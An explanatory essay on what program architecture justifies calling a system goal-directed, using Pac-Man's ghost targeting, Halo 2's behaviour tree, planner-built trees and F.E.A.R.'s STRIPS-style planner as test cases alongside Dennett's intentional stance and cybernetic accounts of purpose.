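# When a system's architecture justifies calling it goal-directed: game characters as test cases

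## What it means to say that a program has a goal

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character controlled by the program, such as a guard or a monster. Game programmers have several ways of deciding what an NPC does next. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states, such as patrolling or chasing, and moves between them by written rules. A behaviour tree is a branching list of behaviours that the program checks in a set order to find the one that applies now. A planner searches, before acting, for a sequence of actions that would bring about a stated result. A utility system scores every available action and picks from the highest. Players talk about the characters in much the same way whichever method is used, saying that the guard wants to catch them or that the monster is trying to cut them off. Philosophers have long asked when such talk is literally true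 of a machine, an animal or a person, and what must be inside it to make the talk true. NPCs are good test cases for this question because their designers have often published how they work.

Two guards in the same game walk the same corridor, notice the player at the same moment and run to block the same exit. The first guard's program follows a table of rules that pair situations with movements. The second guard's program stores a description of a result, "player caught", and before each move it searches for actions that would lead to that result. Someone who only plays the game can't tell the guards apart. Do both guards have a goal, only the one whose program searches, or neither?

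According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, a decision process is at bottom an algorithm that maps input conditions to actions. Many different programs can compute the same mapping. If the game has a finite number of situations, a programmer could build the first guard by running the second guard's search once for each situation and storing the answers in a list. Blair (2018), in the lecture slides *Agents*, calls this sort of thing "faking it": an agent can appear to plan ahead while it only applies reactive rules, which may come from a programmer or from past experience. This may be good enough for a game studio. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues, in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques*, argue that the perception of intentionality often matters more in games than intentionality itself, and that players often credit NPCs with more intelligence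 than they have. They therefore recommend refining state machines over building something more complex. If they are right about players, a player's impression is weak evidence of what is going on inside a guard.

### Two views of what the word requires

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can reason from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We can assume that it will work as its designer intended, as people do with an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in volume is a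 believer in the full sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one. This excludes a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. Adopting the stance is a free choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

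On the rival view, a system has a goal only if it has an inner state that stands for the result and helps to cause the behaviour. This applies to goals what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, on which a movement is an intentional action only if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, caused it in the right way. Most defenders of the theory are realists about those states, holding that one should ascribe them only to an agent that really has inner states with the right content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the corresponding view of belief, called representationalism. On that view, to believe that the left door is open is to have an inner state that stands for the door's being open and is ready for use in drawing conclusions and working out means to ends. Philosophers in this camp differ over what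 such states are like. Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner language, while Fred Dretske took them to be states whose function is to track features of the surroundings. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, even holds that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, though only one of them was intelligent.

If the two guards behave alike in every situation, the intentional stance predicts both equally well, and Dennett has no ground for giving a goal to one and denying it to the other. A realist will want to read the code, and may find that only the second guard's program contains anything that represents a caught player. The two views are closer when the system is more complicated. Dennett grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but with very little content, since the same device with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank. If it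 had more ways of sensing the room and responding to the cold, its inner organisation would have to grow too, until it would work in hardly any other job. So Dennett also expects rich behaviour to severely constrain a system's inner organisation, but he disagrees with the realist about which comes first, because he thinks an inner state counts as a representation only through its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that the stance already fits.

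The same division runs through current research on AI systems, where *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) separates behavioural from mechanistic approaches. Behavioural tests use only what the system does in various conditions, while mechanistic tests read or alter its internal states. Mechanistic tests are hard to carry out on people, and Dennett wrote in 1981 that we do not know how the machinery in our heads produces the patterns that the intentional stance picks up. A thermostat's workings are easy to understand, but it does very little. NPCs fall in between, with fairly varied behaviour and a mechanism that somebody wrote down. Dennett cautions, however, that understanding the inside of a simple system gives very little basis for understanding a human being.

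### Features to look for in the program

The phrase "the right inner causes" is too vague to tell us what to look for in a program. In *Difference-Engines*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky starts from what people expect of something with a goal. It seems to exploit, avoid or ignore the things it meets, as though it were concerned with something that does not exist yet, instead of reacting to them directly. When an obstacle diverts it, it removes the obstacle, goes round it or turns it to advantage. Minsky then asks what kind of process inside a machine could give that impression. Seven features of a program's structure may each be part of the answer.

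- A *stored goal* is a piece of data that names a result for the system to reach, and that someone can change while the rest of the program stays the same. Type a new address into a car's navigation device, and the same device guides you to a different house.
- *Separation of goals and actions* is a design in which one action can serve several goals and several actions can serve one goal. Boiling water will do for tea or for pasta, and someone who wants a hot drink can boil water or walk to a café.
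- An *outcome model* is the system's own record of what each action would change in the world. A commuter knows that one bus ends at the hospital and another at the harbour.
- *Outcome-based selection* is choosing an action because its predicted result fits the goal better than the results of the alternatives. The commuter boards the harbour bus because it stops nearer the office, where somebody else might board it out of habit.
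- *Lookahead* is the number of actions into the future that the system considers before it acts. A shopper who draws cash in order to buy fruit from a stall that takes no cards is looking two actions ahead.
- *Replanning* is looking for another way to the same goal after an action fails. A driver who finds the tunnel closed turns round and takes the bridge.
- *Learning what actions do* is correcting the outcome model from experience. After one cold shower in a new flat, the tenant knows which way to turn the tap.

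A system cannot select by outcome unless it has some model of outcomes and something to compare them with. But a system can store a goal without a record of what its actions would change, and lookahead does not guarantee selection by outcome in the sense above. *Action selection techniques*, a page of notes by Ian Horswill on game characters, sorts the usual methods along two separate dimensions. The first is how far ahead they look, which can be not at all, to the end of the next action, or along whole sequences of actions. The second is whether they choose an action for its effects or for its "activation", a number or signal that represents how strongly the action should run. Planners choose by effects and look along whole sequences. Utility systems and behaviour trees choose by activation and do not look ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations, looks along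 whole sequences but is classed as choosing by activation. Horswill calls the scheme approximate, and notes that some planners do not quite fit it and that behaviour trees can count as several different things.

Of the seven, the stored goal and the outcome model are the easiest to check in source code. Blair's slides explain why they matter in practice. A reflex agent's built-in rules go straight from situation to action, and nothing in the program explicitly addresses the question "what will happen if I do this?" In a goal-based agent, the knowledge behind the decisions is explicit, so a programmer can change the agent's behaviour by modifying that knowledge.

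Game studios adopted planners and utility systems because rules were multiplying faster than programmers could manage them. A state machine with *n* states has up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions from one state to another, so 5 states allow 20 and 20 states allow 380, and somebody has to decide on each. *Utility-based AI for Games* adds that a character's success can depend on its transitions, however carefully the programmer has crafted the states. Jeff Orkin, then a programmer at the studio Monolith Productions, had already argued for planners in *Symbolic Representation of Game World State* because games were outgrowing state machines and rule-based systems. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin 2006) describes the problem in *No One Lives Forever 2* (2002), where every goal contained its own state machine. The game had unfit policemen who stopped to catch their breath during a chase. No other character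 did this, but the chase machine still needed an extra branch to check for it. Late in development, the team decided that characters should switch on the light when they entered a dark room, and had to revise the state machine inside every goal. With a planner, the programmer supplies goals and actions, along with what each action requires and changes, and the program works out the order during play. A utility system also saves labour, because a new action needs a scoring formula but no transitions to and from every other action. Orkin says that existing techniques could have produced any particular behaviour in *F.E.A.R.* (2005), Monolith's first game with the new system, but that combining them all had become unmanageable.

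### The entrance example

Orkin's remark means that the puzzle of the two guards can arise in real games, but real games are too complicated for a clean comparison. A much smaller case is enough. A guard stands outside a building with two entrances, left and right. In each round, exactly one entrance is open, and it leads to the player. Each entrance is open equally often, and a lamp shows which one is open.

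Program A has a single rule: go to the lit door. Program B stores a result, "guard reaches player". It predicts where each of the two doors would lead and picks the one predicted to lead to the player.

Program A always outputs the lit entrance, *L*. Program B always outputs the open one, *O*, because it predicts that the guard can reach the player only through that door. As long as the lamp is accurate, *L* = *O* in every round, so the programs always make the same choice. A guard that picked doors at random would be right half the time and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct choices in a row, so an observer can soon rule out luck. But even ten thousand correct choices would fit both programs equally well. An observer who supposes that the guard wants to reach the player, and that it believes the lit door is the open one, will predict every move of both programs.

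The two programs have little in common internally. Program B has a stored goal, an outcome model and outcome-based selection, and it looks ahead one action. Its goals are also separate from its actions, so if a programmer replaces "player" with "alarm switch" in the stored result, the same two walks can serve the new goal. It neither replans nor learns. Program A has none of the seven features, and a programmer would have to write a different rule to send it after the alarm switch.

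The programs also differ in what information they use, which is easy to confuse with the difference in how they choose. If the lamp breaks, Program A fails and Program B does not, but that alone doesn't show that B has a goal. A third program with the rule "go to whichever door is open" would also work with a broken lamp, without predicting anything. It would behave differently from Program B only if somebody changed where an open door leads or which result the guard is meant to bring about.

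## Pac-Man's ghosts: a state machine that steers toward a target tile

In Namco's 1980 game *Pac-Man*, the player steers a yellow disc round a maze to eat dots, and loses a life if caught by one of four ghosts. The whole game fits in 16 kilobytes of code. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) reconstructs the ghosts' rules from a disassembly of that code and extensive play-testing. The rules form a finite state machine, but two of its three states contain something that looks much like a stored goal.

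### Three modes and a timer

A finite state machine has a list of states, a starting state, a list of events, and a table that gives the next state for each pairing of state and event. The ghosts' states are the modes scatter, chase and frightened. They start in scatter mode, and a timer switches them between scatter and chase. On the first level they scatter for 7 seconds and chase for 20, twice. Then they scatter for 5 seconds, chase for 20, scatter for 5 and chase for the rest of the level. On levels two to four the third chase lasts 1,033 seconds, and the next scatter lasts a sixtieth of a second. According to Mental Floss' *Up Your Pac-Man Game by Learning the Different Strategies of Each Ghost*, the game's designer, Toru Iwatani, made the ghosts' behaviour change every few seconds because constant pursuit would be stressful and perhaps not much fun.

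The other event is Pac-Man eating an energizer, one of four large dots near the corners of the maze. On the earlier levels, this puts the ghosts into frightened mode for a short time, during which Pac-Man can eat them. They then return to their previous mode. A machine with exactly three states and no other memory could not do this, because the frightened state doesn't record which mode preceded it. The programmer has to store the previous mode or split the frightened state in two, with one version leading back to scatter and the other to chase.

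When a ghost is frightened, the program uses a pseudo-random number generator to pick its direction at each intersection. If a wall blocks that direction, or if it would reverse the ghost, the program tries the next direction clockwise until one is allowed. The generator restarts from the same seed on every level and after every lost life, so a player who repeats the same moves exactly will see the ghosts make the same turns.

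### Where each ghost is heading

In chase and scatter mode the program gives each ghost a target tile. The screen is a grid of 28 by 36 tiles, and a target can be on the grid or beyond its edge. In scatter mode each ghost has a fixed target near its own corner. In chase mode the program recalculates the target as Pac-Man moves, using a different formula for each ghost. The last column below gives the targets for one moment of play, with positions written as (column, row) and counted from the top left. Pac-Man is at (14, 20) and moving right, Blinky is at (10, 17) and Clyde is at (20, 26).

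| Ghost | Target in chase mode | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blinky (red) | Pac-Man's tile | (14, 20) |
| Pinky (pink) | Four tiles ahead of Pac-Man | (18, 20) |
| Inky (blue) | Take the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, draw a line to it from Blinky, and extend the line by its own length | (22, 23) |
| Clyde (orange) | Pac-Man's tile if at least eight tiles away, otherwise Clyde's scatter target | (14, 20), from 8.5 tiles away |

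The four ghosts share everything else about the pursuit. As Pittman points out, even chase and scatter differ only in where the target is, and the same steering code runs in both.

### One junction, worked through

Suppose a ghost moving up has just entered tile (10, 11), and the next tile, (10, 10), is a crossroads. The program now selects the exit the ghost will take from the crossroads. It rules out any exit blocked by a wall. It also rules out the exit that leads back the way the ghost came, because ghosts reverse only when a change of mode forces them to. For each remaining exit, it measures the straight-line distance from the tile just beyond the crossroads to the target. With the target at (15, 8), the distances are as follows.

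| Exit | Tile beyond the crossroads | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Up | (10, 9) | √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.10 |
| Left | (9, 10) | √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.32 |
| Right | (11, 10) | √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47 |

The ghost goes right. If two exits had tied, the program would have taken whichever comes first in the order up, left, down, right. If the target moves to (11, 4), the distances become 5.10 for up, 6.32 for left and 6.00 for right, so the same code sends the ghost up.

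The measurement ignores walls. Suppose the target is back at (15, 8), Pac-Man is standing still on it, and the upper exit leads two tiles up to a corridor that runs straight to him. That route takes 7 steps. The route through the right exit goes right 2 tiles, down 10, right 8, up 12 and left 5, for a total of 37 steps. The ghost still goes right, because the first tile that way is 4.47 tiles from the target in a straight line, and the first tile up is 5.10. There are no more junctions on the way and the ghost may not turn round, so it walks the whole loop. At one corner, (20, 20), it is 13 tiles from its target, more than twice as far as it was at the crossroads. A program that searched through routes would have compared 7 steps with 37 and gone up. Pittman illustrates a similar mistake in the real game, where two exits tie and the order of preference sends the ghost left, although a person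 can see that down is better.

### Which features the program has

The stored goal is the plainest of the seven features. The game constantly changes the target without changing the steering code. When only 20 dots remain on the first level, for instance, Pac-Man's tile replaces Blinky's usual scatter target, so Blinky keeps chasing Pac-Man while the other three ghosts head for their corners. When Pac-Man eats a ghost, its eyes travel home because the program gives them a target just above the door of the ghosts' pen.

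The program also has a minimal outcome model, because it computes which tile each exit leads to. It selects by outcome, comparing those tiles by their distance from the target, but it looks only one action ahead. Goals and actions are partly separate, since the same four directions serve every target, but a ghost can pursue a target only by walking. The program does not replan or learn, so if the ghost reaches the same crossroads from the same side, with the target in the same place, it will take the 37-step route again.

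A programmer could remove the one-step prediction without changing any of the ghost's moves. Let the target lie *a* tiles to the right of the crossroads and *b* tiles above it. The squared distance from the crossroads is *a*² + *b*². One step to the right changes this to (*a* − 1)² + *b*², which is the old value plus 1 − 2*a*. A step up adds 1 − 2*b*, and a step to the left adds 1 + 2*a*. The smallest result therefore always belongs to the exit in whose direction the target lies farthest. In the worked example *a* is 5 and *b* is 2, so the ghost goes right. The rule "turn in the direction in which the target lies farthest" reproduces every choice, including the ties, without predicting where an exit leads. Removing the target would be harder, because the programmer would then need separate steering rules for Pac-Man's tile, the tile four ahead, each of the corners and the pen. So the case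 that a ghost has a stored goal is stronger than the case that it selects by outcome.

Calling the program a state machine does not count against either claim, because the term describes how the program moves between modes and leaves open what happens inside each one. Any program with limited memory, including a planner, is a finite state machine in the mathematical sense, though game programmers use the term for a short, handwritten list of states. Programmers' labels don't help either, since the "goals" in *No One Lives Forever 2* contained state machines.

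The Goombas of *Super Mario Bros.*, which Roberts's *AI-Man* compares with the ghosts, are a better contrast because they simply walk left and right. A patrol script like this could have two states, walking left and walking right, and switch between them at a wall. It would have no variable that stores a place to reach, and a programmer who wanted the enemy to guard a door would have to write new rules. The ghosts lose their target in frightened mode, when the random draw determines their direction. By the test of a stored goal, a ghost therefore has a goal in only two of its three states.

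### Purpose as the correction of error

Engineers had built machines that steer toward targets long before *Pac-Man*, and in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that such machines have purposes of their own. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. They admit that "can interpret" is vague, and reserve the stricter term "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the object uses the gap between its present state and the goal to correct what it does next. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

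Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A clock does not qualify because its orderly movement leads to no final condition, and a gun does not because someone can fire it at random. A thermostat also works by negative feedback, because warmth above the setting shuts the heating off.

Blinky meets the feedback condition in chase mode, because his choice of exit depends on distances that change when Pac-Man moves. The rewritten Blinky that never predicts where an exit leads also meets it, because the target's position still controls his turns. The feedback account therefore requires less than outcome-based selection does. Even a thermostat satisfies it, though a thermostat only compares one temperature with one setting and has no alternatives to rank. But a correction has to come in time to be useful, and a ghost can correct its course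 only at junctions. On the 37-step route, its distance from the target grows for long stretches without correction.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish feedback with prediction from feedback without it. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus to its current position, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Blinky is like the amoeba. Pinky's program targets the tile four ahead of Pac-Man whatever the distance between them, so Pinky only resembles the cat, though players can easily believe it is laying an ambush. If Pac-Man comes straight at Pinky from close by, the target tile falls behind Pinky, which then turns off at the next junction if it can. Expert players get rid of Pinky this way, with one quick reversal just before its program chooses a direction, a trick that would work less well on a cat that extrapolated the mouse's path and timed its run to meet it.

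### Targets that do not exist

Taylor (1950) criticised the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noting among other things that its definition of behaviour covers a perfectly still object with other things moving around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor objected to almost everything in their essay. The most troublesome objection to such theories concerns goals that a system never reaches or that are absent. If a goal guides behaviour by sending signals, as Rosenblueth and colleagues suppose, an absent goal cannot guide anything.

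Israel Scheffler gave the standard example in 1963. A cat crouches at a mousehole, and no mouse comes out. The cat surely has a goal, but there is no mouse to send it signals, and its crouching would fit waiting for a bird just as well. The natural repair is to say that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, argues that this does not work as it stands. Suppose the cat prefers salmon, and its owner would have produced some just as the mouse appeared. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, though it was waiting for one. The repair also gives the cat too many goals, since, as Scheffler noticed, it would also have gone after a bowl of cream. One could add "provided that nothing gets in the way", but if that means "provided that nothing stops the cat from catching the mouse", the claim becomes true of everything and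 explains nothing. Tugby therefore takes seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, one that explains what they would do but does not reduce to it.

*Pac-Man* also has missing targets, since all four scatter targets lie outside the maze, where no ghost can go. Each ghost heads for the corner nearest its target and circles there until the mode changes. An observer might decide that the ghost is guarding the corner or resting. Even an observer who guessed that it was heading for a tile outside the maze could not always tell which one, since neighbouring tiles may well produce the same circuit. The program stores the exact target as a pair of coordinates and uses them to steer the ghost, without any signal from that location.

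This favours another reply that Tugby mentions, on which an inner representation fixes the goal even if the system never attains it. Tugby worries that simple machines can hardly be said to represent anything literally. For the ghost, the question is whether two numbers in memory can stand for a tile. The steering code connects them with a tile by measuring distances from that position and picking exits accordingly. The same numbers would not be a target if they were in the part of memory that keeps the score. A realist can accept this and still hold that the ghost's goal consists in the numbers in that role, while Dennett would say that the role alone accounts for the goal.

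A program can steer toward a different target from the one its designers intended, so their intentions can't reliably settle what its goal is. When Pac-Man moves up, an arithmetic overflow puts Pinky's target four tiles above him and also four tiles to the left. Nobody at Namco meant to send Pinky there, but the program still uses that tile to rank the exits.

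## Halo 2: a tree of behaviours in fixed order of priority

*Halo 2* (2004) is a shooting game in which the player fights several species of alien, sometimes alongside friendly marines. Its characters have a much wider range of behaviours than Pac-Man's ghosts, such as taking cover, searching for an enemy who has slipped away, climbing into vehicles and running away when their leader dies. Yet the part of the program that chooses among these behaviours contains nothing like a ghost's target tile.

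### How the program picks a behaviour

Damian Isla worked on the *Halo 2* AI as a programmer at the studio Bungie and explains its design in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (2005). The program arranges about 50 behaviours in a tree. Behaviours at the ends of branches perform actions, such as throwing a grenade, while those higher up only decide which of their children to run. Isla's slides on *Halo 3*, *Building a Better Battle*, show a simplified tree in which the root's children are fight, search, hide and idle, and the children of fight are melee, shoot and grenade.

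Each behaviour has a yes-or-no relevance check for whether it can run at the moment. The parent usually works down a prioritised list of its children and runs the first one that passes. The program repeats this many times a second, so a higher-priority behaviour can interrupt a lower one as soon as its check succeeds. Some parents run their children in sequence or pick one at random, but the prioritised list is by far the most common scheme. Isla compares it to the way people solve problems, thinking first of the best thing to do and, failing that, of the second best.

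A fixed order causes trouble when priorities depend on the circumstances. In Isla's example, a character should fight rather than get into a nearby vehicle, unless the player is in the vehicle, in which case the character should get in too. Isla handles this with an impulse, a list entry that has its own yes-or-no check but only refers to a behaviour defined elsewhere. The list becomes:

1. Player-in-vehicle impulse (runs "enter vehicle")
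2. Fight
3. Enter vehicle

Suppose a marine has an enemy in sight and an empty vehicle nearby, and the player is on foot. The impulse fails its check and "fight" passes, so the marine fights. Then the player takes the vehicle and drives up. On the next pass the impulse succeeds, so the marine stops fighting and gets in. If the enemy had died while the player was still on foot, the first two checks would have failed and the marine would have got in because of the third entry.

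The obvious alternative is to score the behaviours, as a utility system does, with a bonus for the current one to stop the character flipping back and forth. Isla found this feasible with two or three behaviours but almost impossible with twenty or more, at least for a designer who wants a very specific set of priorities. Twenty behaviours form 190 pairs, and a designer who changes one behaviour's score to correct its order in one pair may upset its order against the other eighteen. However, fixed priorities don't suit every choice. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, discuss a proposal to use scores for some choices, since whether a burglar should flee from the police or fight them depends on things like having a getaway car.

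Some entries are in the tree only briefly. Leaders seldom die, so the program would waste computing time if it checked a "flee because leader died" impulse on every pass. Instead, a death triggers a separate piece of code. If the dead character was a leader, this code inserts the impulse at a particular place in the tree of each character that receives the news, and the impulse stays there for a second or two. Its place in the tree lets more important behaviours take priority, so a character that is already getting into the player's vehicle should carry on, while one that is fighting may flee. Isla stresses that a behaviour's place in the tree matters as much to the decision as its relevance check.

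Bungie's designers also gave characters different personalities by changing what was in the tree. Grunts, the small cowardly aliens, have unusually many impulses to retreat. A designer can also assign a "style", a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. Aggressive styles forbid self-preservation, and defensive ones forbid charging and searching.

### What the tree leaves out

In the tree, "search", "flee" and "self-preservation" are only labels for pieces of code. If a programmer swapped the names "search" and "flee" throughout the program, every character would behave as before. The tree doesn't store a result to reach, such as "safe from the player", or work out which behaviour would bring it about. The relevance checks concern the present situation, such as whether the player is in a vehicle, and the program runs the first behaviour that passes, without predicting its outcome. The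 tree therefore has no stored goal, outcome model or outcome-based selection, and it doesn't look any actions ahead.

Moving down the list differs from replanning, though it can look similar, because the next entry need not serve the same end as the one before it. For example, a marine that gets into a vehicle when nobody is left to fight is not doing so as another way of fighting. A behaviour can have several parents in the tree, so the design reuses actions in different circumstances, but not for different goals. The program also stores the fact that a search for a particular target has failed, and gives up on that target, but it doesn't use the failure to correct any record of what searching achieves.

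The characters have something closer to beliefs. For each potential target, the program records details such as where the character last saw it, and updates them only with what that character could perceive. If the player sneaks away, the record becomes false, but the character still acts on it. Isla describes such characters as believing things that are not true. A realist about mental states could accept that a grunt has a belief about where the player is and still find no desire in the tree.

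Bungie's developers did the reasoning about ends. They decided that joining the player in a vehicle should take priority over shooting at the enemy, and the program stores that decision as an order of entries, without the reason for it. If a later version made vehicles into death traps, marines would keep climbing in until a programmer moved the entry. Isla writes in his *Halo 3* slides: "Designer provides the strategic intelligence". He is describing the tactics of whole squads, but the remark applies equally well to the list of priorities.

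Once the tree has selected "fight", the program chooses a place to shoot from among points that the designers have put on the map. It looks for a point with a clear line of sight to where the character believes the target is, at a good range for the character's weapon. This is close to outcome-based selection, because the program compares what the character could do from each point. The movement code then finds a route to the chosen point. According to Microsoft's documentation for the game's AI, an Elite (one of the larger aliens) destroys an obstacle in its path only if it has no other convenient way to reach its destination. So a character walking to a firing point has a goal at least in the sense that a ghost has one. But the program has no stored result that fighting, fleeing and driving would be alternative ways to achieve.

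### Motives made easy to guess

Isla wanted an untrained observer to be able to make reasonable guesses about a character's internal state, and to explain and predict its behaviour. Ideally, the player thinks that the grunt ran away because the player's energy sword frightened it, and that it turned to fight because it was cornered. Isla says that one of the team's primary goals was to support this running story in the player's head.

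When a studio adjusts its characters until players see motives in them, players will see motives whether or not the program stores a goal. This weakens the player's impression as evidence of a stored goal, because an impression supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Because the design is readable, the impression is still good evidence of what triggers a behaviour. A player who thinks the grunts fled because their leader died has correctly identified the event that put the impulse into the tree. But the player can't infer a stored goal from this, since a grunt whose program stored "safe" as a desired result might run in just the same way.

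Players' judgements also depend on things that have little to do with how a character makes decisions. *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a talk by Butcher and Griesemer on the first *Halo*, reports what players thought of the game's enemies in two playtests. With weak enemies, 8% of players called them very intelligent and 20% called them not intelligent. With tough enemies, the figures were 43% and 0%. If toughness was the only difference between the versions, it raised the share of "very intelligent" answers fivefold without any change in the decision-making. The speakers' notes give advice on making enemies appear intelligent, but no advice on making them actually intelligent.

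### A tree built backwards from a goal

The developers of *Halo 2* chose the order of the checks in its behaviour tree. A planner can also build a behaviour tree, ordering the checks to reach a goal. Such a tree is harder to classify, because its checks are fixed once it is built, but the planner included each one to help reach the goal.

Colledanchise and Ögren use the example of an agent that has to get inside a house. The planner starts with a single check, "inside house?", and looks for an action that would make the answer yes. "Go inside" would, but it requires an open door. The planner therefore replaces the single check with three nodes:

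1. Inside house? If so, report success and do nothing.
2. If not, is the door open?
3. If it is, go inside.

Two kinds of node join these. A fallback tries its children in order until one does not fail, and a sequence continues through its children only while each succeeds. If the door is shut, the second check fails and so does the whole tree. The planner can then expand "door open?" in the same way, so that the agent opens the door if it is unlocked, and otherwise breaks it open if the door is weak and the agent has a crowbar.

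Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016), in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*, applied the method to a simulated robot that had to put a green cube in a goal area. Four expansions turned the check "cube in goal area?" into a tree for fetching and placing the cube. If the cube slips out of the gripper, the check "cube in hand?" fails and the robot picks the cube up again without the planner. If somebody puts the cube in the robot's hand, the robot skips the steps for fetching it. The tree had no branch for an obstacle in the robot's path, so when one appeared, the tree failed and the planner added a branch. Moving the obstacle required an empty hand, but the robot was holding the cube, so the planner moved the new branch earlier in the order and the robot put the cube down first. Roboticists still build trees this way. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted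 Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) uses such a planner in a programming tool, though it notes that writing down the knowledge a planner needs takes substantial work.

Much of that knowledge is an outcome model. *CABTO* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a state of the world is a set *s* of true statements, and each action *a* has a list of statements that it makes true, add(*a*), and a list that it makes false, del(*a*). The state after the action is

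(*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*),

or the old statements plus the added ones, without the deleted ones. Opening the door adds "door open" and deletes "door shut". The planner uses this record to decide where each action belongs. The finished tree doesn't need it, and none of the three nodes above states what going inside would change.

If a studio uses the planner during development and ships only the finished tree, the tree still contains much of the goal, because its first check tests for the result itself and the other nodes are arranged around that check. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes the same arrangement in lists of rules and calls it the regression property. Every action normally brings about a condition higher up the list, and the condition at the top is the goal. A higher place in a generated tree can thus mean that the agent is nearer the goal, whereas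 in *Halo 2* it means that the behaviour is more important. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, point out that an operator can therefore read the reason for an action off its branch. For example, a robot is moving to an object to get near it, so that it can grip it and put it where it belongs.

Ögren and Sprague also prove that an agent following such a tree reaches its goal within a time *Nτ* if the tree divides the possible situations into *N* stages, the agent spends at most *τ* in each stage, and it only ever moves on to a later stage or to the goal. For example, if opening the door and going inside take at most 5 seconds each, and nobody shuts the door again, the agent is in the house within 10 seconds. The proof requires knowing what the actions do, but the tree does not have to contain that knowledge.

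The finished tree no longer has a stored goal in the sense used so far, because changing the goal would mean rebuilding the rest of the tree. If somebody replaces "inside house?" with "in the garden?" and leaves the other two nodes alone, an agent standing in the street will still walk through the open front door. The first check only determines when the agent may stop, while the rest of the tree determines where it goes. A ghost, by contrast, turns toward a new tile as soon as the program changes the coordinates.

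The entrance example gives the same result. If a planner compiled Program B into fixed checks, the guard would stop if it had reached the player and otherwise go to whichever door was open. That is the rule of the third program, which makes no predictions, preceded by a check for the player. The extra check never affects which door the guard chooses.

A realist might still say that the tree has a goal, though a built-in one. The check "inside house?" arguably represents the result and helps cause the behaviour, because its answer starts and stops the agent. For someone who judges by inner causes, the planner's role in producing the tree doesn't settle whether it has a goal, because a programmer could have typed the same three nodes by hand and that tree would work identically.

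The compiled tree also handles only the situations the planner accounted for. Nilsson notes that systems which compile their goals into circuits in advance must allow for every contingency, and so need more circuitry than any one run will use. If somebody bricks up the front door, the house tree will fail in the same way every time it runs. The robot of Colledanchise and colleagues keeps its planner while it acts, so a failed check can trigger a search for new actions. If that robot is given a different goal condition, the planner can build a different tree, so the stored goal belongs to the planner and the tree together.

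## F.E.A.R.: a planner that searches for actions to reach a goal

*F.E.A.R.* (2005) is a shooting game in which the player fights squads of soldiers who take cover, throw grenades and dive through windows. Each soldier's program contains a planner that runs during play and works from a goal held in memory. If the goal changes, the planner can produce different behaviour straight away, whereas somebody would have to rebuild the house tree to change its behaviour.

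### Goals with the instructions built in

Monolith's earlier spy game, *No One Lives Forever 2*, also gave its characters goals, typically about 25 each. Orkin's *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* lists sleeping, patrolling, investigating and chasing among them. Each goal calculated its own relevance, and the most relevant one took control of the character. That goal then ran a sequence of steps that a programmer had written into it as a state machine. The sequence could branch only where the programmer had put a branch.

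The goals shared no information, so the results could look absurd. If the player shot a character working at a desk, the character would finish the work, stand up, push in the chair and then fall to the floor. Orkin explains that only the "work" goal held the information that the character was sitting, so that goal had to make the character stand before the "death" goal could take over.

A goal of this kind included a test for whether the character had achieved it. But the programmer had already fixed the steps, so the test, like the first check in the house tree, could only determine when the character stopped. Orkin says Monolith also in effect split the goal of killing an enemy in two, with one version for characters holding a weapon and another for those using a mounted gun. Both versions had the same desired result, so the two "goals" differed only in means.

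### From a robot to a soldier

For *F.E.A.R.*, Orkin adapted a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had designed for a robot. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program that searches through descriptions of possible worlds for one in which a given goal is true. It moves between descriptions by applying operators such as "go" and "push". Each operator has a precondition, a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete, the same format that the house planner uses. The program assumes that everything not on these lists stays the same, so it doesn't have to prove after every step that the other statements are still true.

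In the worked example, the robot is at place *a*, object B is at *b* and object C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. The program looks for operators that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal, then for ways to meet those operators' preconditions. Its plan is to go to *c*, push C to *b*, and then push B from *b* to *k*. The goal doesn't specify where C should end up, and the program leaves this open until it finds that pushing C to *b* would put the robot in the right place to push B.

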